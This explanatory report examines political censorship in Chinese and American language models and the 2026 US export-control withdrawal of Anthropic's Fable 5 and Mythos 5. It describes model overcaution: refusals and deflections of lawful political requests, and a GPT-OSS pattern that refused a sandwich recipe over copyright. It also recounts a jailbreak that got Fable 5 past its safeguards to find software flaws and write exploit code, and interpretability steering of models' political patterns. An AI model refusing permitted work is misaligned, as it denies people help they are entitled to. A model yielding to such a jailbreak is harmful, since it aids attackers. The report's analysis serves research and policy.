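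When the researchers repeated the requests in Chinese, organising raised refusals by about as much as before, but the gap between China and foreign countries shrank by 42 points. Some of the restriction had shifted to deflections, which sent the user to official channels or hedged heavily without openly declining. Deflections made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. Even when the researchers counted deflections as failures to help, the gap stayed smaller in Chinese.

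A foreigner who writes in English may face a more obvious restriction on Chinese politics than a user in China does. An audit that counts only open refusals would miss much of the restriction in Chinese-language answers. Two AI reviewers classified the answers, and their classifications closely matched human ones on a sample of 480, though a full human check was still under way.

### Why the overall gap depends on the models compared

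Liu, Yu and colleagues also compared the overall refusal rates of Chinese and American models, but this evidence was much weaker. They used 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as rigging elections and censoring the press, and 58 similarly severe non-political ones, such as requests for help with cybercrime. Chinese models refused more often overall, and the gap was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests, which would suggest that the Chinese models were especially sensitive to politics.

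With only four models on each side, that figure could easily be chance. There are 70 ways to divide eight models into two groups of four, and about 17 of them would produce a difference at least as large. The result also changed with the choice of models:

- **Without GPT-4o:** the difference fell slightly, to 16.8 points.
- **Without GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash:** it disappeared, at −0.9 points.
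- **With the small Qwen2.5-7B added to the Chinese group:** it was 13.1 points.

GPT-4o and Gemini were the most permissive American models. The other two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, distinguished between political and other harmful requests about as much as the Chinese models did. The American average therefore depended mostly on which American companies the researchers picked.

The requests also make this a poor test of censorship, because most people would want a model from any country to refuse to help rig an election. Pan and Xu asked for facts about Chinese politics, which American models almost always supplied, so the gap they found is much better evidence of censorship. Comparing the same model's answers about different countries avoids the problem altogether, because a model's general caution affects all its answers alike.

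### Writing that criticises China

Models may also differ in what they will write for a user. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests whether models will turn claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media into social media posts. Some Chinese models did this less often than most Western ones, which could mean that they recognised propaganda or avoided politics. To find out which, the researchers also asked for posts based on 50 neutral facts, such as France's hosting of the 2024 Olympics, and on 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as the mass detention of Uyghurs. They used four wordings for each claim.

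The table gives a selection of the 19 models. A post counted only if it stated the claim at full strength.

| Model | Developer's country | Neutral facts | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | United States | 98% | 90% |
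| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 70% | 83% |

Ten of the 19 models fell by no more than 10 points when the claims were critical of China, and Claude Opus 5 rose by 14. OpenAI's models fell by 12 to 18 points, which may reflect caution about disputed wording more than favour to Beijing. One of the claims was that Taiwan is "a de facto independent nation", and a post that softened it would not count. DeepSeek and Kimi fell by 55 to 78 points, which is too much for such caution to explain.

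GLM 5.2, from Zhipu, shows that a Chinese developer can offer a model that writes freely about Tiananmen or Xinjiang, at least in English and through the service the researchers used. But it was permissive in general, and also wrote full-strength posts for 76% of the state-media claims, more than any of the other three Chinese models. A customer who chose it to avoid Chinese censorship would also get a model that readily helps propagandists.

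In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US Commerce Department, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. The department also promotes American AI abroad, so its findings are most convincing where independent researchers agree with them, as they do about DeepSeek's refusals.

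State-friendly framing can affect practical advice too. *DeepSeek for healthcare*, a medical paper, describes researchers asking DeepSeek about lead poisoning in Shaanxi, a Chinese province where parents had protested. The model's answer supported suppressing the protests and limiting press coverage, on the grounds that false information could cause "unnecessary social panic". This is one example, but a health official might well ask an AI system how to handle such an incident, and the advice would then include a political judgment.

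### Whether American models protect subjects of their own

None of these audits tested American models on a set of well-supported claims critical of the United States, such as claims about drone strikes or the surveillance that Edward Snowden disclosed. Pan and Xu asked American models only about Chinese politics, where an American company has little at stake. The audits therefore provide much more evidence about what Chinese models avoid than about what American models avoid.

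The country-swapping experiment offers a partial test. Its foreign cities included Washington, Chicago and Boston, and the four American models refused none of the requests set there, including those to organise against the government. They showed no sign of shielding American institutions from lawful protest. The published rates imply that they refused about 45% of the requests to organise people in Chinese cities but hardly any requests only to write about politics, perhaps because they treat organising in China as dangerous for the user. Whatever the reason, an American model would often refuse to help an activist in Shanghai with a lawful petition.

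In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with that of Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and searched for patterns that only one of them had. In Qwen they found a pattern linked to agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. In Llama they found one linked to American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is different from other countries and better than them. When they strengthened the Llama pattern, a balanced answer became an assertion of American superiority.

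Without intervention, Llama gave the balanced answer, while Qwen refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Llama's pattern appeared in four of five runs of the analysis, and Qwen's in all five. The Llama result is better evidence that an American model has learned a patriotic way of talking than that it imposes one on its users.

Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political patterns, but they were surprised to find a pattern in GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened it, the model refused even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. American models do restrict some subjects, but this restriction protects a company from lawsuits.

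One of the refusals that the 2025 executive order complains about came from a model that would not produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races. If the description is accurate, that restriction came from the developer's own judgment and offended the government in power. In China, by contrast, the refusals that researchers have measured match what the law demands. American companies may still avoid subjects for their government's sake. To test this, researchers would need to ask models about American wars, intelligence agencies and allies, then ask the same questions about another country.

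### When a restriction travels with the model

A downloaded model isn't subject to filters on the provider's servers, but it keeps any restrictions trained into its weights, and these may survive further training.

Kimi K3 seems to have both kinds. Moonshot's own filter blocked 55 of the 200 requests for posts critical of China before the model could answer. Even if Kimi had written full-strength posts for all 55, its rate would have risen only from 24% to about 52%. That is far below its 88% for neutral facts, so the filter cannot explain the whole gap. Much of the rest probably comes from the weights, although Quelle and colleagues could not separate the effects of a model's training from everything else a provider does to its answers.

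In 2025, DeepSeek's hosted service also used a filter that returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" for four of the 646 topics in Qiu and colleagues' audit. A company running its own copy of R1 would not see that message, but it could still get the 72 evasive answers if they came from the weights. Qiu and colleagues note that another team found a much higher rate of censorship in smaller models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen on R1's output, so the hosted service is not always the most restrictive version.

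Jiralerspong and Bricken provide the most direct evidence that some of the restriction is in the weights. They worked with the models' internals, where no provider's filter could interfere. When they weakened the pattern they had found in Qwen, it gave a more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square. They found a similar pattern in a newer DeepSeek model built on Qwen. DeepSeek and Qwen are both Chinese, so the pattern could have come from either. Liu, Yu and colleagues also tested a small open-weight Qwen, but their main results group it with a small Llama. That group refused 36.8% of requests about China and 22.2% of those about foreign democracies. These are combined figures, so they don't show how much Qwen contributed.

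Further training can change these habits, depending on its purpose. Uganda's Sunflower still gave answers favourable to Beijing after further training, but its developers had been working on translation and farming advice, not on what the model would say about China's political system.

In February 2025, Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on subjects that China censors. Perplexity reported that the model had kept its ability to reason. It published the new weights for anyone to download, and the Chinese government cannot reverse such a change.

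R1 1776 leaves the original model unchanged, and other companies can still download and build on that model. A developer who wants to retrain a model also has to know which subjects to check. Tiananmen is an obvious one, but few people would think to ask about travel to Mutianyu. The new answers also reflect Perplexity's judgment of what is true and balanced. Perplexity named its version after the year of the American Declaration of Independence, so it would not have suited a customer who wanted a model with no national association.

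## How home states have used and claimed their AI systems

Perplexity could retrain DeepSeek's model because it had the weights. Customers of a hosted model depend on the provider and on any government that can give it orders. In June 2026 the US government used that power over two of the most capable models in the world.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that defend software, through Project Glasswing.

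According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to bar all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone, but its older models stayed available.

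The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June the government dropped the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

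### The legal instrument

The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter. Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

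Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department can use one to tell a single company, privately and without public consultation, that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the June letter the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

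Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law allowed Lutnick's order. He cited a rule on military intelligence that covers specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the order also applied to Canadians and Britons. He also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology. But it is unclear whether someone abroad who queries a hosted model receives an export, because the weights never leave the provider's servers. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote use, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

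The government's best reply is that a foreign rival can train its own model on a hosted model's answers, so access gives away some of the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this a stretch, since the same rules exempt finished software from the relevant control even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and thinks some answers, such as a working cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. That would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

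A legal technology company sued the government on 23 June. Four members of the House, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick whether his department had tested other companies' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). But Anthropic had obeyed within hours, so the government did not have to defend its reading of the law in court first.

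### The reason for the order and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick did not explain the danger in his letter. Anthropic later wrote that the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and used it to make the model identify software flaws.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. He said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls when the company refused. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the flaws the model found were minor and already known. In a fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic added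 that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then ran the same tests on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic has an interest in this finding, which covers only the tasks in Amazon's report. If the finding is right, the order stopped foreign users from using an American model for tasks they could still do with a Chinese one.

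In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from its military contract. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some people saw the June order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The dispute shows that an American developer can refuse its government's demands, at least when they come as contract terms, though Anthropic did not refuse a legal order.

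Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. In its view, a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic had worked with the government to train. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Users in every country got it. According to Bove, Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

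This was a security measure, and Anthropic mentions no request about political content in its account. Still, a government used the threat of continued withdrawal to change how a hosted model treats customers abroad. The company also promised the government early access to important new models, dedicated staff and computing power for joint work, and advance copies of its reports on misuse.

### Early access and the limited release of GPT-5.6

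Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that seemed to rule out compulsory controls. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their cyber abilities. Developers and officials would choose the trusted partners together.

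Under one clause, nothing in that section authorises a compulsory licence for new AI models. The clause limits only its own section, so the Commerce Department was still able to impose a licence under export law.

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, gave access to a small group of partners, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who the partners were, but Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that the government had to approve each of the 20 or so first customers. OpenAI objected that this process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and global partners. Anthropic's models were still restricted, so it was hard for OpenAI to treat a request from the same government as optional.

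The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, so foreign customers have no published rule for when they will get a new American model. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The executive order does not exclude foreign partners, but its purpose is to protect American networks, so a hospital in Ohio has a better claim to early access than one in Lyon.

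### What allies said and what they did

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, avoided blaming the United States. He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada and others would be wrong not to diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Members of the European Parliament from the liberal Renew Europe group were harsher (Renew Europe, 2026, *The suspension of access to Anthropic’s frontier AI models*). Christophe Grudler, from France, said that the United States held a real "kill-switch" over essential technologies and was willing to use it. Bart Groothuis, from the Netherlands, said that Europe would face "digital colonization" without its own models and open-weight models.

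The European Commission was more careful. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners and described the security problem as shared (The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*).

Few of these reactions involved money or law. France went furthest, announcing that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier and citing the withdrawal as a reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Austria only asked the EU to explore hosting Anthropic inside the bloc, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*. Europe's largest AI spending plan, InvestAI, is older than the dispute. The Commission announced it in February 2025, and it aims to mobilise 200 billion euros from public and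 private sources.

Companies reacted faster. Alex Stamos, security chief at the American firm Corridor, said they were hurrying to sign backup contracts with non-American suppliers of open-weight models. The Japanese developer Sakana AI advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. Even Palantir urged customers abroad to use open-weight models to control their own fate.

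CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese competitors gained ground. But American companies had been moving to cheaper Chinese models for months, so the withdrawal can explain only part of the gain.

### How governments and companies describe their AI

The American government talks about AI models differently from ordinary exports, despite their wide use. On 23 July 2025, the day he signed the order against "woke" AI, Trump signed another to promote exports of the American AI "technology stack". The export order told the Commerce Department to help groups of companies sell foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications. Its stated aim was to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, offered the stack to countries willing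 to join an American "AI alliance".

A buyer who accepts the whole package depends on American companies at every level, so one government could cut off the chips, the cloud service and the model. Through its export programme, the Commerce Department asks foreign governments to rely on American AI, but its June letter gave them a reason not to.

The June 2026 executive order states its goal as national security and "global AI dominance". A presidential memorandum three days later directed the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government thus regards these commercial products partly as equipment for its own agencies.

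OpenAI uses similar language when it sells abroad. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments local data centres and customised versions of ChatGPT. It said it would coordinate the programme with the US government, and presented it as "democratic AI", an alternative to the kind that authoritarian states would use to consolidate power. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies that does not allow political parties, so "democratic" seems to describe the supplier's country more than the customer's. The label is also partly a sales argument, because OpenAI competes with DeepSeek for these contracts.

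China's leaders describe AI as an international public good. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, offered to share Chinese technology, and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. China's action plan from the same conference promotes open-source communities and help for developing countries.

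Developers who download DeepSeek or Qwen get something close to what Li described. Anyone can use the weights, and one person's use does not reduce another's. But private companies made these models and chose to release them, and Alibaba has kept its latest ones closed. China's government also benefits diplomatically from the comparison with American suppliers, and Lutnick's letter made that comparison more favorable to China without China giving anything up.

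### China's legal powers over companies and data

China's government has broad legal means of obtaining information its companies hold. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. It also forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

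These laws matter most for DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' data to China. Some lawyers read Article 7 narrowly, because it says that cooperation must follow the law and another article requires respect for individual rights. But a company could test that reading only in courts that answer to the Communist Party. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with Chinese surveillance agencies, but did not publish the evidence. The legal power is therefore much better documented than its use on chatbot records.

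Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider that receives a valid legal demand must hand over data it controls, including foreign users' data, even if the data is stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft manager told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement.

Such a demand can yield only the data that the provider keeps. Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so it could study jailbreaks. The policy has a sound security purpose, but it also means a court could order the release of more records. The main difference between the two countries is that an American company can fight its government in independent courts, as Anthropic was doing over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label.

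China can also withhold technology. In 2020 it added algorithms for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports. That gave it a say in any sale of TikTok, whose Chinese parent company would need a licence to transfer the algorithm. China could restrict exports of model weights too if it came to see open releases as a loss.

### What each form of delivery allows

| How a customer gets the model | Can a government withdraw it? | Can a government have it changed? | Can a government obtain what users type? |
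|---|---|---|---|
| From the developer's own service | Yes, the home state can order the developer to stop | Yes, for all users at once | Yes, by legal demand to the developer |
| A closed model through another company's cloud | Yes, the developer's home state still can | Yes | Yes, from the cloud company or the developer, if they keep it |
| An open-weight model on a rented server | Only the server company's home state can end the service | No, although the server company can add filters | Possibly, from the server company |
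| An open-weight model on the customer's machines | No | No | Not through the developer |
| The next version of an open-weight model | The home state can block its release | Yes, before release | Depends on where it runs |

Anthropic also sold Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Their cloud customers lost access too, and Anthropic had to restore it separately. Using a European cloud company would not have helped much, because Lutnick's letter covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country.

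The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that American export rules exempt widely disseminated software, which adds legal protection to the protection that copying already gives it in practice. Private weights are more exposed to export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the export control list and left open ones off it. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, but Rozenshtein still considers weights the clearest target for export controls, since they are the technology itself.

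An open release therefore protects a customer only once it has downloaded a copy. If better versions stop coming, the copy still works but falls behind. That may not matter for sorting invoices, but it would matter a great deal for defending a bank's software against attackers with newer models.

### Whether the June case shows the limits of state power

*The Anthropic episode*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, argues that the order was not an anti-European kill switch. The models disappeared in the United States as well as in France and Japan. On this reading, officials used export control to deal with a safety problem because it was the only tool available, and the restriction on foreigners was a side effect. The government had to back down from a complete ban in under three weeks, while technology executives lobbied against it and allies complained.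 According to Rozenshtein, the government had its own reason to act quickly, because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry.

That is a good argument against the idea that the United States set out to punish its allies, but it is weaker as reassurance. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell who they were. Lutnick's letter distinguished people by nationality, and when he relaxed it on 26 June, American organisations got Mythos 5 first. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its international partners.

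Greenberg Traurig has since advised companies to identify which of their users are foreign nationals and to prepare for similar orders. If providers learn to check nationality quickly, the next order could cut off foreigners alone. Americans, whose objections helped make the June order politically difficult, would then have much less reason to object.

The ban's short duration is also ambiguous. It ended after Anthropic had changed its safeguards and promised closer cooperation, so the government gained something from it. The reputational damage has not yet driven away much business. Closed models, most of them American, still accounted for most spending on OpenRouter in November. A foreign customer who believes the order was a clumsy safety measure can still conclude that it needs a backup, because a clumsy order would interrupt its work as much as a hostile one.

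### AI sovereignty and assured access

Proposals for reducing this dependence differ mainly in whether a country builds its own AI or secures better access to other people's.

A fairly small country can build its own model, but it may still depend on foreign technology. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with up to 70 billion parameters that they trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. It did not match the best American models, and the supercomputer runs on chips from the American company Nvidia. South Korea chose five groups for its domestic model programme, including the large national company Naver. In January 2026 the government dropped Naver because its entry used a component from Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and so failed a test of independence.

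Countries could share the cost. Euronews (2026) suggests that Europe pool its scattered computing power with Britain, Canada and Japan. Together they could train larger models than any of them could alone, but they would have to agree on who pays, who gets access first, and whose law governs the result. If one partner could block another, the arrangement would recreate the problem on a smaller scale. The partners would still buy most of their chips from Nvidia, and American export controls apply to those too.

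The US law that prompted Austria's idea of bringing Anthropic to Europe would also restrict the move. Anthropic would need permission to move a controlled model out of the United States, and a branch in Vienna would remain subject to American rules as long as it used American technology. The plan could work only if the US government agreed to it, in which case Europe would have little need for it.

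Another approach is to seek guarantees. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it lost. An AI developer could make a similar promise and leave a sealed copy of a model's weights abroad. But sending the weights there could require a licence, and someone would still need enough chips and skilled staff to run the model.

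Only the US government can give a guarantee against its own orders, and it has written exemptions for allies before. The 2025 rule that controlled model weights also capped exports of advanced chips, but it exempted 18 allies and partners. The exemptions covered Germany and France but not Austria, so even a favourable rule divided the EU. The next administration rescinded the rule after four months. An executive promise is thus feasible but easy to withdraw, while an act of Congress or a treaty would last longer but be much harder to obtain.

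AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* warns that losing the most capable models would eventually make Europe's industry second-rate in productivity. If so, a weaker domestic model is a poor substitute for access to those models, and Europe needs both. Ballesteros and Lundblad (2026), in *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open*, argue that Europe's choices will depend on the capacities it builds now. Skilled staff and data centres are useful whichever supplier a country ends up with, because it needs them to run even a downloaded model at scale.

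Customers' cheapest protection is a fallback they have tested in advance. Greenberg Traurig recommends that companies find every tool that calls a restricted model, including those that automatically switch to the newest version, and check that a substitute complies with their contracts and data rules. Anthropic's older models would have served many customers in June, and its tests suggest that Kimi could have done some of the same security work.

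A broader order, however, would also cut off a fallback from the same developer. A fallback from another country's developer would remain available, but the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. A Dutch company that kept a copy of one in reserve would be safe from a letter like Lutnick's, but it would still depend on China for the next version and would have to check which topics are missing from the copy's answers before using it for anything political.
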